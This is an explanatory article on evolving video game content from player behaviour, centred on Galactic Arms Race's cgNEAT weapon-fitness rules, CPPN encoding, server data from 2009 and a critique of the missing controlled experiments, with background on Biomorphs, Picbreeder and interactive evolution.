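# Evolving Game Content by Watching What Players Use: Galactic Arms Race, Petalz and the Question of Engagement

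## Evolving content with people as the judges

Some video games evolve their own content. The software creates variants of an item, such as a weapon or a flower, records what players do with each one, and breeds the next batch from the ones they favor. Hastings, Guha and Stanley (2009) introduced the space shooter Galactic Arms Race in *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game*. Its players collect weapons descended from the ones other players fired most. In Petalz, a social network game, players breed flowers. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) includes both among the prominent examples of evolved game content.

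The approach belongs to procedural content generation, the creation of game content by algorithm. Studios use it largely because artists and level designers cost money and players get through new material quickly. The technique was already in use in 1984, when the game Elite fitted hundreds of star systems into a few tens of kilobytes by storing each planet as a handful of numbers and expanding them when needed, as Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues recount in *Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (2011). But a generator like Elite's produces dull planets as readily as interesting ones, so something has to sort them.

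### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Suppose a weapon consists of two numbers, the width of its spray and the speed of its shots. An evolutionary algorithm begins with perhaps twenty random pairs. It tests each weapon and gives it a fitness, a number that sets how likely the weapon is to become a parent. It then replaces the worst weapons with new ones, made by changing copies of the better weapons slightly at random (mutation) or by mixing the numbers of two parents (crossover). The algorithm tests the new set and repeats the process. Each pass is a generation, and over many generations the surviving pairs move toward values that score well on the test.

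The drift depends on children resembling their parents. Togelius and colleagues' taxonomy gives an example of how this can fail. A designer could store a maze compactly as the seed of a random number generator, but neighboring seeds produce unrelated mazes, so evolution does no better than picking seeds at random.

The other requirement is a test. A program can measure the path to a maze's exit, and an artificial driver can try out a racetrack. But there is no agreed formula for fun or beauty, and Togelius and colleagues thought that any attempt to write one would have to rest on conflicting assumptions. Interactive evolution avoids this problem by having a person judge the content. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, describes it as an evolutionary technique "whose fitness function is replaced by a human user". The person only has to prefer one picture to another, without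 needing a theory of why it is better.

### From Biomorphs to Picbreeder

Richard Dawkins wrote the first program of this kind to accompany *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), his book on natural selection. According to Bullock (2006), the screen shows nine symmetrical line drawings, or biomorphs, and when the user picks one, nine new variants of it replace the old set. Nine genes control a biomorph's development, according to the *London Review of Books*' review of the book. A child inherits its genes from a single parent. *Revived from near extinction*, an article on the program, explains that a mutation may slightly raise or lower a gene's numerical value.

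A user who picks one of nine options twenty times can make 9²⁰ different sequences of choices, about 12 quintillion, although many of those sequences will end in much the same drawing. But the user can choose only among shapes that the programmer has given the genes the ability to express. Dawkins recalled on the website of the Watchmaker Suite, a collection of his programs, that a whole new range of forms opened up when he added a gene for segmented bodies, "which I actually had to program in".

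Karl Sims, a computer artist, gave users a much richer range of forms to explore. In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), he bred images, textures and animations. The genetic code of each image was a mathematical expression that computed the color of every pixel, and mutation altered the expression itself. His installation *Genetic Images* (1993) let the public do the selecting. A supercomputer displayed 16 images on an arc of screens. According to Art and Electronic Media, visitors stood on sensors in front of the images they liked best, and those images survived and reproduced. Visitors gave no scores, but they knew they were choosing images by where they stood.

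Scott Draves moved crowd-judged evolution online in 1999 with Electric Sheep, a screensaver whose users' computers share the work of rendering abstract animations called "sheep". Users vote for a sheep they like by pressing an arrow key, and popular sheep live longer and leave more offspring. Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures, let each visitor evolve their own line. A visitor could start from random images or "branch" by continuing from a picture somebody else had evolved, so a line could keep evolving after one person lost patience with it. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, took this kind of collaboration as the nearest model for their own work on groups of people who evolve designs together.

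### The genetic code of weapons and flowers

Picbreeder stores each picture as a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. Galactic Arms Race does the same with its weapons, and Petalz with its flowers. A CPPN is a small neural network, a set of simple functions joined by weighted connections, that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a value for it. To draw a picture, the software runs the network once per pixel and colors the pixel according to the result.

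The functions in the network determine how its patterns look. The sine function repeats, so sin(10x) gives vertical stripes. The Gaussian e^(−x²) has the same value at x and −x, so anything the network computes from that value alone is also symmetrical. For example, sin(10·e^(−x²)) gives stripes whose left half mirrors the right. If the network also receives the distance from the center, d = √(x² + y²), then sin(10d) gives rings. Hastings and colleagues note that a designer can bias the system toward certain kinds of pattern by choosing which functions are available.

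A formula is also much shorter than the content it generates. A maze of 100 by 100 cells, stored cell by cell, takes 10,000 numbers, which Togelius and colleagues regard as more than many search algorithms can handle. A CPPN with a dozen weights can fill the same grid, or one a hundred times larger, because the software can sample the formula at any resolution. In Galactic Arms Race the network controls the glowing particles that make up a shot, and in Petalz it determines a flower's shape and color.

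The networks evolve through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT starts with very small networks. Mutation usually adjusts the weights and occasionally adds a connection or a new node, so early generations settle broad features and later ones elaborate on them. Mating is difficult when networks have grown in different ways. If one parent lists its nodes as A, B, C and the other lists the same nodes as C, B, A, simply splicing them can produce A, B, A and lose C. NEAT avoids this by giving each new piece of structure a permanent number when it first appears, and lining up pieces with matching numbers when two networks mate. The standard algorithm also sorts networks into species to protect new structures from competition, but Hastings and colleagues left this out because players do the selecting in their game.

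### Why people tire

People judge content well but slowly. Takagi called human fatigue the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution and put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. One art program in his survey shows 20 images per generation, so a user who lasts 20 generations judges 400 images, which takes about 33 minutes at an assumed five seconds each. This is a tiny run compared with ordinary genetic algorithms, which use large populations over hundreds of generations. Evolving 100 candidates over 200 generations would require 20,000 judgments, or nearly 28 hours at the same pace.

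Researchers have tried to make judging less work. Takagi reports tests in which a coarse scale of five or seven levels tired people significantly less than a fine one, on which they had to choose between giving a picture 62 points or 63. Quiroz and colleagues let the user pick only the best item, or the best and the worst, from a small sample of a large population, and estimated the fitness of everything else from its similarity to those picks. This cut the number of evaluations tenfold, but their "user" was a simulation that preferred strings with more ones in them, so the result is better evidence about the search than about how tired a real person would get. Pei and Takagi (2024), in *Research progress survey on interactive evolutionary computation*, still describe nearly all the work in the field outside applications as an effort to reduce the burden on users.

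The problem is worse in games because a player has to try a weapon to judge it. If each trial takes thirty seconds, the same 400 judgments take three hours and twenty minutes. Players of a space shooter have also come to shoot things, unlike visitors to an art installation, who have come to judge pictures. Hastings and colleagues argue that constantly asking players what they like and what the game should produce next would disrupt the experience. That would reduce the fun the ratings were meant to measure.

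### Watching instead of asking

Galactic Arms Race and Petalz use what players already do in the game as evidence of their preferences. An explicit rating is a judgment that a person gives on purpose, such as a score, a like or a pick from a menu. Clicking on a biomorph and voting for a sheep are both explicit ratings. A usage signal is a record of what a person does with an item, from which a preference is inferred. Players leave usage signals when they fire, keep or throw away a weapon, or when they display or buy a flower.

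The distinction follows one in Togelius and colleagues' taxonomy, which separates explicit data, such as questionnaires and spoken comments, from implicit data. Their implicit category covers more than usage. It includes how often or how long a player chooses to interact with something, when the player quits, how hard they press buttons, and their eye movements and facial expressions. They say explicit questions can interrupt play unless the designer works them into the game, while implicit data are often noisy, inaccurate, coarse or late.

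Random noise in people's judgments may be tolerable. Takagi cites simulations, based on measured fluctuations in those judgments, in which the noise had little influence on the search. Consistent errors are a bigger problem. If players constantly fire an ugly weapon because it kills quickly, more data will only confirm that they use it, not that they like it. The 2009 paper treats the two as the same in a parenthesis, where it explains content that players like as content they "use often".

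Usage is also most informative about content that players can refuse. The taxonomy calls such content optional, as opposed to the necessary content a player must get through to progress. Every player who finishes a game has crossed its compulsory dungeon, including those who hated it. When a player drops a weapon after ten seconds, the designers learn something, and the player loses very little. The small loss matters because mutation produces plenty of duds, and an unusable gun is a nuisance, while an impassable dungeon would end the game.

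### The loop and what it is for

When a game evolves content from what players use instead of asking them what they like, it runs in a loop, and its designers make choices at each step. They decide what the software can generate, as Dawkins did when he wrote the segmentation gene, and which items each player gets to see. A user who picks one of nine biomorphs on a screen has seen and rejected the other eight. But a player in a large online game may never have come across a weapon she would have loved, so a low usage count for that weapon is not evidence of her taste.

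The designer must also choose what to record. This could be the number of shots fired, the minutes a weapon spent in a player's inventory, or the price somebody paid for a flower, and these measures may disagree. Finally, a rule must use the record to decide which items reproduce. The rule might favor the item that one player used most, or combine all players' behavior so that the majority determines everyone's next weapons. In Galactic Arms Race, an extension of NEAT called cgNEAT does this while the game is running.

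Picbreeder had already spread the work of selection across many people. A game that evolves content from what players use could spread it further, because playing takes no extra effort. Thousands of players, none of whom set out to design anything, could steer a search with no fixed goal through an endless space of weapons, giving it more human direction than a panel of raters could provide before tiring.

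The same method also serves engagement optimization, which means choosing content to maximize how much time people spend, how often they come back, or how much they pay. Hastings and colleagues hoped from the start that a stream of new weapons would keep players "engaged longer", but they also hoped that evolution would relieve developers of some of the work of making content.

When a player fires a spiral gun for ten minutes, the software can compare that use with her use of the other guns she was carrying, which gives imperfect evidence of which gun she prefers. If it instead credits the gun with the ten minutes she stayed online, it gets evidence of what keeps her playing, which may not be the gun she prefers. A maddening gun might keep her playing until midnight, while a superb one might let her finish her mission and go to bed. The server logs could be identical under both scoring methods.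 Whether the players direct the search or the search influences them depends on what the loop rewards and on how well what they do with an item matches what they would choose if asked.

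## How Galactic Arms Race turns weapon use into selection

In Galactic Arms Race, players fly ships against aliens, pirates and, online, each other. They earn money and experience, but the main reason to keep fighting is to find better guns, and the game continually generates new ones. *Evolving Content In The Galactic Arms Race Video Game* (Hastings, Guha and Stanley, 2009) introduced cgNEAT (content-generating NEAT), the algorithm that creates these guns. Hastings and colleagues described its rules in more detail in a journal paper that December.

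### What a gun's genes control

The software runs a gun's CPPN, the small network that serves as its genes, once per frame of animation for every particle in flight. The inputs are the particle's position on the game's flat plane (pₓ, p_z) and its distance d from the point where the gun fired it, along with a constant. The outputs are the particle's velocity for that frame and its color:

(pₓ, p_z, d, constant) → (vₓ, v_z, red, green, blue)

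By the next frame the particle has moved, so the same network can give it a different velocity, and its path bends. If the network always returns a forward speed of 10 and no sideways speed, the particle flies straight ahead. If the sideways speed is 4·cos(d) instead, the particle weaves from side to side. A forward speed of 20 − d makes it slow down and settle about 20 units away, where it hangs like a mine. One gun that evolved in early testing, which the developers named the corkscrew, first spreads its particles widely to block incoming fire, then draws them together to hit a distant target.

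Mutation changes these paths a little at a time. Hastings and colleagues show the networks of three successive generations in one lineage. The oldest gun fires a wavy blue pattern. Its child has ten connections instead of nine and some altered weights, and it fires a tighter yellow pattern. The grandchild differs from the child only in its weights, yet it looks much like the blue grandparent, with a tighter pattern.

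The developers also limited what evolution could reach. Their first release pushed every particle forward, so no gun could shoot backward. They removed the push after finding that backward-moving particles could make compelling patterns, such as hurricanes. Like Dawkins's segmentation gene, this change allowed forms that users could not have produced through selection alone.

All the evolved guns fire bursts of the same strength and with the same number of particles, so evolution can change only the pattern. If some guns did more damage per particle, players would fire those, and the usage data would mostly reflect damage.

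Some patterns are still much more useful than others. Particles can intercept enemy shots, so a slow, wide spray makes a good shield, while a fast, narrow stream hits distant targets sooner. Hastings and colleagues say that the guns therefore have no single order from worst to best. That is plausible for a spray compared with a stream, but a gun that shoots due left is worse than either for nearly everything. Making the guns equally strong removes strength as a reason to choose one over another, but it does not separate the patterns players enjoy from the patterns that win fights.

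### Taking, firing and discarding

When a player destroys an enemy station or a space blob, which is a kind of boss, the game creates a new weapon and leaves it floating in space. The weapon emits a miniature preview of its particle pattern that behaves exactly as the full-size weapon does. The weapon cannot reproduce yet, because cgNEAT draws parents only from weapons that players already hold.

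The player now decides whether to take the gun. She has seen its preview but has never fired it, and her ship has only three weapon slots, so she has to compare it with the weapons she is carrying. If she takes it, she chooses a slot and drops the weapon that was there. A gun she leaves behind never joins the breeding population.

Taking a gun only makes it eligible to reproduce. Its fitness, and so its chance of reproducing, depends on the player firing it. She makes that decision repeatedly during a battle, when she already knows how the gun handles.

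A player also selects when she discards a gun, which removes it from the population whatever its fitness. She can keep a gun with the lowest possible fitness in her ship for months, or discard one with the highest as soon as she finds something she likes better. The game never creates a second copy of a gun, so a discarded favorite survives only through descendants that players have picked up.

These decisions can easily conflict. A player may carry a shield gun on every mission but fire it only when she is surrounded, so its fitness will be close to the minimum. She might also fire a new gun heavily for an hour because it is strange, then drop it. If cgNEAT set fitness by how long players kept a gun, the shield gun would reproduce instead.

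Galactic Arms Race's *Research* page explains that the limited slots force players to give up the weapons they like less, and that players do not need to understand evolution to contribute to it. But the game's weapons screen displays each gun's fitness, the number of shots fired and a rotating model of the network. A player could therefore fire a gun into empty space to raise its fitness and get more guns like it. The server would record this explicit rating as ordinary use.

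### How firing becomes fitness

A simple count of shots would have caused two problems, according to Hastings and colleagues. Some guns need more shots than others to do their job, such as the wall guns that block incoming projectiles. People who play more would also have more influence, because they fire more. The developers' rule compares the guns one player carries with each other. While she fires a gun, its fitness f rises at a constant rate r, and the fitness of each other gun in her ship falls at the same rate:

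- the gun she is firing: f → min(1000, f + r)
- each other gun she carries: f → max(1, f − r)

The arrows show the change over one unit of firing time. Fitness stays between 1 and 1,000. It changes only while she is firing, so her guns do not lose fitness while she explores or shops. The paper does not give a value for r, which affects only how fast fitness changes.

Fitness follows recent behavior because a gun loses points while the player fires another. Suppose r is one point per second, and a player whose old favorite has reached 1,000 switches completely to a new gun that starts at 1. The two guns are level after 499.5 seconds of firing, a little over eight minutes. If fitness were a running total of firing time and the old gun had been fired for ten hours, the new one would need ten hours to catch up. Hastings and colleagues wanted the decay to bring out emerging trends, and it should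 do that well.

The decay works less well for wall guns. A gun that works only under constant fire takes up a larger share of its owner's firing time, so its fitness still rises faster than that of a gun that works in two bursts. The decay only prevents the wall gun from keeping its lead after the player stops using it.

### How the game picks a parent

When the game creates a new gun, there is an 80% chance that it is the offspring of a weapon some player holds, a 10% chance that it comes from the spawning pool, and a 10% chance that it is random. The spawning pool is a set of good weapons that the developers evolved in advance. Random guns have one to four hidden nodes and random weights.

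For offspring, the software chooses the parent by roulette selection. Each gun gets a slice of an imaginary wheel in proportion to its fitness, and the software spins the wheel. The chance that a new gun is the child of gun i is therefore

0.8 × fᵢ / (the sum of the fitness of all guns in the population)

In a single-player game the population is the player's three guns. If their fitness values are 600, 300 and 100, the sum is 1,000 and the chances are as follows.

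| Source of the new gun | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Child of the gun with fitness 600 | 0.8 × 600/1,000 | 48% |
| Child of the gun with fitness 300 | 0.8 × 300/1,000 | 24% |
| Child of the gun with fitness 100 | 0.8 × 100/1,000 | 8% |
| Spawning pool | fixed | 10% |
| Random | fixed | 10% |

The software chooses which gun to breed from by lottery, so the least-used gun still produces a child in about one drop out of 12. If the software always chose the gun with the highest fitness, the other two would never reproduce.

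The child is a mutated copy of a single parent. The general version of cgNEAT allows two weapons to mate, as NEAT does, but the developers left mating out of the game. A player who fires a weapon a lot will therefore find variations on it rather than exact copies. The Steam page for a later version of *Galactic Arms Race* likewise says that new weapons elaborate on popular ones and that the algorithm "does not simply respawn weapons that people like".

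### Starter weapons, the spawning pool and the archive

New players begin with starter weapons, which shoot in a straight line, because most random networks make poor guns and the developers did not want a newcomer's first hour to depend on luck. Starter weapons gain fitness like any other gun when players fire them, but they cannot reproduce. If the roulette lands on one, the game supplies a weapon from the spawning pool instead. In the example above, if the gun with fitness 100 were a starter weapon, its 8% would go to the spawning pool, which would supply 18% of new guns.

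At the start of a single-player game, all three guns are starters, so the roulette wheel always lands on one of them. As a result, 90% of drops come from the spawning pool and 10% are random. Nearly all of the player's early choices are among guns the developers had already approved, and her behavior begins to affect selection only once she has taken one of them and fired it. Hastings and colleagues say the pool exists mainly because there is no data on preferences at this stage. The pool also keeps variety in the population later, when the roulette might otherwise narrow it.

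Players can get more starter weapons at any time by selling evolved guns they do not want, which also earns them in-game money. A player may therefore sell a gun because she dislikes it or because she needs the money, and the effect on evolution is the same.

The game also adds any gun that players have fired about 800 times to an archive of popular weapons. In multiplayer, the host server stores the archive. The developers can study the archived guns, add them to the spawning pool or arm computer-controlled enemies with them. Unlike the fitness value that drives evolution, the archive's shot count covers a gun's whole life and never falls. The shield gun that its owner fires only when surrounded may reach 800 shots after a few months with its fitness still close to 1. The archive would then preserve it even though the roulette had almost never picked it as a parent.

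These pools and percentages give game designers considerable control over evolution, as Hastings and colleagues acknowledge. At least a fifth of new guns do not depend on what anyone has fired. A designer who wanted more control could raise that share to half, and players would notice only that the guns had changed.

### Why a gun needs more than half the firing

The fitness rule has a consequence that the paper does not mention. Take a gun that a player uses for a share p of her firing time, and let T be the total time she spends firing. She fires this gun for a time pT, during which it gains rpT. She fires her other guns for the remaining (1 − p)T, during which it loses r(1 − p)T. As long as its fitness stays between the floor and the ceiling, the total change is

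rpT − r(1 − p)T = r(2p − 1)T

The gun's fitness therefore changes at a rate proportional to 2p − 1, so it rises steadily only when p, the gun's share of its owner's firing time, is greater than one half. Only one of a ship's three guns can have that share, so the fitness of the other two falls toward the minimum over time, however useful they are.

Suppose the player whose guns have fitness values of 600, 300 and 100 uses them for 60%, 30% and 10% of her firing time, and r is again one point per second. After ten minutes of firing, the main gun has gained 120 points and the second has lost 240. The third would have lost 480, but its fitness can't fall below the floor. The values are now about 720, 60 and 1. The second gun's chance of producing the next drop has fallen from 24% to about 6%, although she still uses it for 30% of her firing time.

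This disadvantages the kind of weapon that Hastings and colleagues single out as interesting. Early testers found guns that the developers called wallmakers, which put up a wall of particles in front of the ship, and tunnelmakers, which lay a line of particles on either side of it. The paper explains that players can switch between these and more offensive guns as the situation demands. A player who does this will usually spend more time attacking than defending, so although she can keep her wallmaker, she will rarely find new weapons bred from it.

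If no gun gets more than half the firing, every gun loses fitness, as happens when a player divides her time 45%, 35% and 20% among three guns. Once they are near the floor, their fitness values mostly reflect the last minute or so of play. With r at one point per second, a gun that she has just fired for a minute has a fitness of about 61, while the other two have 1, so it gets about 97% of the selection wheel in a single-player game. New guns appear when she destroys a station or a boss, so the next one she finds is likely to be a child of the weapon she used to finish that fight, even if she prefers another for the rest of the game.

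In multiplayer the same effect gives more influence to players with a single favorite. Suppose one player uses the same gun nearly all the time and its score has reached 1,000, while another switches among three guns and has just fired one of them for a minute. The first player's gun is about 16 times as likely to be the next parent as the second player's current gun. Yet the second player may enjoy her weapons just as much, and may well enjoy them more.

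The threshold is one half because the developers made the loss equal to the gain. If idle guns lost fitness at half the rate, the change would be proportional to p − (1 − p)/2, or (3p − 1)/2. A gun would then gain whenever it got more than a third of the firing, which is an equal share among three. The second gun in the 60/30/10 example would still lose fitness, but at an eighth of the speed. Someone who thinks a favorite is the weapon a player uses most of the time may prefer the original rule. The developers choose between these definitions when they set the rule, and the same firing by players would produce a different number of wallmakers under each.

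### How the ceiling limits heavy players

Hastings and colleagues capped each gun's fitness at 1,000 so that people who had played for a long time would not have a disproportionate effect. The rules also limit the combined fitness of a player's three guns. Suppose that every gun starts at 1. Whenever a player fires a gun, that gun gains fitness and each of the other two loses the same amount unless it is already at the floor of 1. The total can therefore rise only when both idle guns are at 1, so it cannot exceed 1,002.

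Even a player with a thousand hours behind her therefore cannot have two guns at 1,000. (A player whose guns all started at 1 could not quite reach the round numbers in the roulette example, but she could get to 540, 270 and 90, which give the same chances.) On a full server where each of the 32 players has one gun at the ceiling, each of those guns gets about 3.1% of the wheel, no matter how long its owner has been playing.

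The ceiling gives the players on a server at a given moment more equal weight, but over a week the people who are usually on the server still have most of the influence. The population consists of the weapons held by players who are in the game at the time, so a person who plays for 40 hours has her guns available for selection 20 times as long as a person who plays for two. The heavy player also destroys more stations, and each one she destroys makes the game create a new gun that she is well placed to take or leave. A newcomer also needs time to reach the ceiling, although at one point per second this takes less than 17 minutes of firing.

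### One player or thirty-two

In the single-player game, the breeding population is only three weapons. Hastings and colleagues call evolution in this mode "to some extent greedy", meaning that it tends to keep breeding from the current favorite instead of exploring. If the player has one gun with a fitness of 1,000 and two at the minimum, almost 80% of all drops are children of the first.

They give two reasons why the search does not get stuck. First, the player sees a preview of every drop and decides whether to take it, so she judges many more weapons than the three she holds. Second, one drop in five, on average, comes from the spawning pool or the random generator, so ten drops have an 89% chance of including at least one weapon that is not a child of any gun she owns.

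More than twenty people tested this mode for at least an hour each before the public release. A tunnelmaker appeared in the second generation of its lineage, a wallmaker in the fourteenth, and a gun that fires a wide, ladder-like wave in the forty-second. Some guns were unlike anything the developers had imagined. This is good evidence that one person's play can lead to varied and unexpected weapons, but weaker evidence that the player's preferences produced them, because the developers chose which guns to show and no comparison group received guns bred from randomly chosen parents. Useful weapons can appear after one or two mutations with little selection, as the tunnelmaker may have.

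In multiplayer, the population includes every weapon held by up to 32 players, so a full server has at most 96 possible parents. A player can find the child of a stranger's gun. Each child has only one parent, so the game does not average everyone's tastes into one weapon. If 24 players have a spread gun at maximum fitness and the other eight have a wall gun there, about three quarters of the offspring will be spread guns and one quarter wall guns. The eight will find wall guns less often than spread guns, but a majority vote would have given them none.

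Hastings and colleagues think this sharing also helps balance the game. If one player finds a gun powerful enough to upset the competition, its variants become available to others in proportion to its use, so her advantage should not last. But a devastating weapon that its owner saves for difficult moments will have few children, because she fires it less than half the time, and a mutated child may lack whatever made its parent so strong. Better balance is therefore a reasonable expectation, but the paper does not measure it.

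### Editing the genes by hand

*Interactive Genetic Engineering of Evolved Video Game Content* (Hastings and Stanley, 2010) describes the Weapons Lab, an extension of the game that lets a player influence the guns more directly by editing the network inside a weapon she has found. At a space station, she sees the network as a three-dimensional model with a list of its connections. She can raise or lower the weight of each connection with arrow buttons and fire the gun immediately to see what has changed.

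In the lab, she can change the weights, but she cannot add or remove connections or replace the functions in the nodes. A modified gun therefore usually keeps its general character. A spread gun, for example, remains a spread gun with a different spread. Hastings and Stanley wanted players to keep searching the galaxy for new weapons instead of building everything in the lab. They see evolution as the global search and the lab as a local search around a gun the player already likes.

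Saved changes enter the gene pool. If the player takes her edited gun into a multiplayer game and fires it a lot, roulette selection may choose it as a parent, and somebody who has never visited the lab may pick up its offspring. She has then deliberately designed part of a stranger's weapon, which nobody can do by firing alone. Her edit still spreads through the same fitness rule as everything else, so if she makes a beautiful gun and fires it for a third of the time, it will have few descendants.

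To use the lab, the player has to trade in "neuralium isotopes", the game's name for the evolved weapons she finds. The developers wanted to limit how often people edited their guns and to give them a reason to keep collecting when they did not need a new one. Before the lab, taking a gun suggested that the player had looked at the preview and liked it, although she might also have wanted to sell it. With the lab, she might also take a gun whose pattern does not interest her so that she can trade it in there. Such guns should have little effect on evolution as long as she never fires them, since their fitness stays at the minimum, but pick-up counts would overstate how attractive the weapons were.

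Hastings and Stanley present the lab as a proof of concept, showing two evolved guns with two edited versions of each. They had not yet released the feature to the public. They hoped some players would want to customize their guns enough to play longer and spend in-game currency on it, but they said manipulating the weights could be either rewarding or frustrating, and only more testing with players would settle it.

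## What the Galactic Arms Race server data show

The developers gathered most of their evidence on a public server at the University of Central Florida, which admitted up to 32 players at a time and began recording on June 2, 2009. Hastings and colleagues report its records as of July 30, when it held 1,007 player accounts. That total excludes another 236 accounts that a database error destroyed during a rush of new players.

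| | Total | In proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons generated | 379,081 | 376 per account |
| Weapons picked up | 132,722 | 35% of those generated |
| Weapons fired at least 800 times | 5,209 | 3.9% of those picked up |
| Shots fired | 23,657,178 | 178 per weapon picked up |
| Kills | 1,467,438 | 1.6% with starter weapons |
| Highest generation | 98 | average of 16 |

This is a lot of selection by the standards of interactive evolution. The server created almost as many weapons per account as the 400 images a patient user of Takagi's art program would judge, and players made their choices during a game. But the server counted every weapon it created, whether or not anyone looked at it. A gun that appeared behind a player fleeing from pirates counts as one she left behind, even if she never saw it.

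Hastings and colleagues think players took only 35% of the weapons because they used the previews to choose, and left guns that looked worse than their own or too similar to them. That is probably the main reason. The 35% also includes guns that players took to sell, so it is only a rough measure of how many they found attractive.

Shot counts are better evidence that players were choosing. Fewer than 4% of the guns players took were fired 800 times or more, but those guns account for at least 4.1 million shots, more than 17% of the total. Players evidently tried many guns briefly and used a few heavily. Some of this comes from differences between players, since someone who plays for 60 hours has more time to fire any of her guns 800 times.

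The generation counts also reflect choices. A gun can reproduce only from a player's ship, so somebody must have picked up every ancestor of the gun in generation 98. The paper does not make clear whether the count includes generations that the developers bred before the release. The gun was not necessarily better than its ancestors, because each child adds a generation whether or not it improves on its parent.

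About 73% of the accounts passed level 20, which took at least two or three hours, and 89 were between levels 181 and 200, near the top of the game. People clearly found the game playable. But levels, money and missions keep people playing shooters whose guns never change, so the hours played do not measure how much players liked the evolving weapons. The players were also self-selected. In a July 2009 notice on the technology news site Slashdot, *Experimental Video Game Evolves Its Own Content*, Stanley told readers that the weapons kept developing new behaviors based on what users had liked. The notice attracted many players, and some of them presumably came to see this.

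### The guns players favored

Hastings and colleagues sorted popular guns into nine styles, using the archive of heavily fired weapons and a second archive of 1,662 guns that had killed other players. One style is the wall gun, which the early testers had already found. Multispeed guns fire a fast central shot that hits distant targets and slower shots on either side that act as a shield. Some multispeed guns are also tunnelmakers. Goop guns drop slow clouds that work as mines, and plasma guns fire erratic bursts that are hard to dodge.

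Guns in the same style sometimes came from separate lineages. Players in different parts of the galaxy may have wanted the same thing, or the networks may produce these patterns easily. The server's examples include tunnelmakers that appeared after only three or four generations, and the early testers' tunnelmaker had appeared even sooner. Vortex guns, which fire a spinning cloud like a tornado, include one from generation 3 and another from generation 51. At least some of the styles therefore needed very little selection to appear, although players may still have kept them in circulation by firing them.

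Styles also went in and out of fashion. Hastings and colleagues conclude that the system is valuable mainly because it keeps supplying alternatives as players tire of old favorites, more than because it finds a single best gun. This is a sensible aim for a game, but they give no dates or counts for the fashions, and boredom is only one possible cause. Only guns carried by people online could reproduce, so if three players had all the goop guns and logged off, no new ones could be bred from them until one of the three came back. The mix of players changed too, since the developers released a new version on July 6 and the Slashdot notice appeared two days later.

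When players fought each other, they more often favored guns whose particles fly a fixed distance and then stop, leaving a hazard in space. Hastings and colleagues report this without numbers, and their way of identifying favorites is flawed because a gun entered the player-versus-player archive by killing a player. Stationary hazards that kill players who fly into them might therefore appear often in the archive even if few players enjoyed using the guns that create them.

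These fights also had little influence on how the guns evolved. Only 9,038 kills, or 0.6% of the total, were of other players. The fitness rule counts all firing equally, so people who wanted guns for dueling mostly chose among descendants of guns that others had used against aliens and pirates.

### Why starter weapons are a weak control

Hastings and colleagues treat the straight-firing starter weapons as an experimental control. Players above level 50 held 1,641 guns, of which 70, or 4%, were starters. (That total is three guns each for 547 players, the number above level 40 according to the paper's table of levels. The real cutoff was therefore probably 40, though this makes little difference here.) Because players could always trade evolved guns for starters but seldom kept starters, Hastings and colleagues infer that players preferred the evolved weapons.

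They almost certainly did, but they would probably have abandoned the starters even if evolution had contributed nothing, because each player could replace a starter with the best of several hundred drops. Suppose every drop is a random gun with a 1% chance of being better than a starter. A player who sees 376 drops has a 98% chance of finding at least one such gun, and on average she finds nearly four, enough to fill her ship.

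The two kinds of gun also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that watching players improved the evolved ones. An evolved gun may appeal to a player because players' firing selected its ancestors, because the developers put a good ancestor in the spawning pool, or because the network code makes colorful, curving shots that look better than a straight line. It may also appeal to her simply because it is new, whereas she has known the starter gun since her first minute in the game. The comparison does show that the software can generate guns people would rather use than a plain one, which was worth establishing.

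The game already contained a better control. On average, one drop in ten was a random gun, about 38,000 over the two months, and the game chose at random which drops these were. The developers could have compared the share of random guns that players picked up with the share of guns bred from those in use that they picked up. Both kinds appeared in the same battles with the same previews, and players could not tell where a drop came from.

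The paper gives a single pick-up rate for all drops combined, so it doesn't show whether players took the children of earlier guns more often than random guns. If players had taken 15% of the random guns and 38% of the children, for example, inheritance would clearly have mattered. Those figures still wouldn't have shown how much of the advantage came from good ancestors in the spawning pool. The developers could have checked that by testing whether children of heavily fired guns did better than children of guns that players carried but rarely fired.

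### The experiments nobody seems to have run

Hastings and colleagues recognized that they needed a more rigorous study and proposed several. One was to release two versions of the game, one with evolved weapons and one with a fixed set made by hand. Another was to use a hidden flag on each account to decide which kind of weapon a player received, then see whether the weapons players found affected how long they stayed interested.

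Either design would test whether evolved guns are worth having, which is what a studio would most want to know, but it would not show why. Players who keep finding new guns may stay longer than players with the same thirty, even if the new guns are random. A shared server also complicates the hidden flag, because players with fixed weapons would still meet evolved ones in battle, and fewer players' choices would shape the evolving population.

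Their third proposal comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. One group of players would get guns from the normal game, another completely random guns, and a third guns from novelty search, an algorithm that rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones, whatever their quality. Each group would rate its weapons. The game was designed to avoid explicit ratings, but players can tolerate a few interruptions for a study. All three groups would get a constant supply of new guns, so a higher score for the normal game would be hard to attribute to novelty alone.

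A fourth group would make the result clearer. Its guns would be children of weapons in players' ships, with each parent equally likely to be chosen whatever its fitness. Any advantage of the normal game over this one would have to come from the firing data. If there were no advantage, this would mean that selection happens mainly when players take and discard guns, which they would still do in the fourth group, and that counting shots adds little.

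The server had enough players for this kind of experiment. With three groups of about 335 accounts each, it would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of accounts passing level 20.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of the game. The publications listed on the Galactic Arms Race site describe the algorithm and the results from 2009, but neither they nor Hastings and Stanley's paper on the Weapons Lab include a controlled comparison. The closest test was of enemies, not weapons. Robison, of the University of Idaho, reports that evolution made his team's game, Darwin's Demons, progressively harder.

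### Does evolution balance the game?

Hastings and colleagues expect evolution to keep the game balanced, because variants of any dominant gun spread to other players. They compare this to evolutionary arms races in nature, in which opposing species keep adjusting to each other.

The mechanism should work to some extent. Suppose a player on a full server has an unbeatable gun at maximum fitness, each of the other 31 players has one favorite at the maximum, and all the remaining guns are near the minimum. About one drop in 40 will be a child of the unbeatable gun. If everyone finds drops equally often, somebody will have a variant by the time each player has found one or two. But any particular player can expect to wait about 40 drops for one, a tenth of what the average account generated in two months, and mutation may have spoiled the gun by then.

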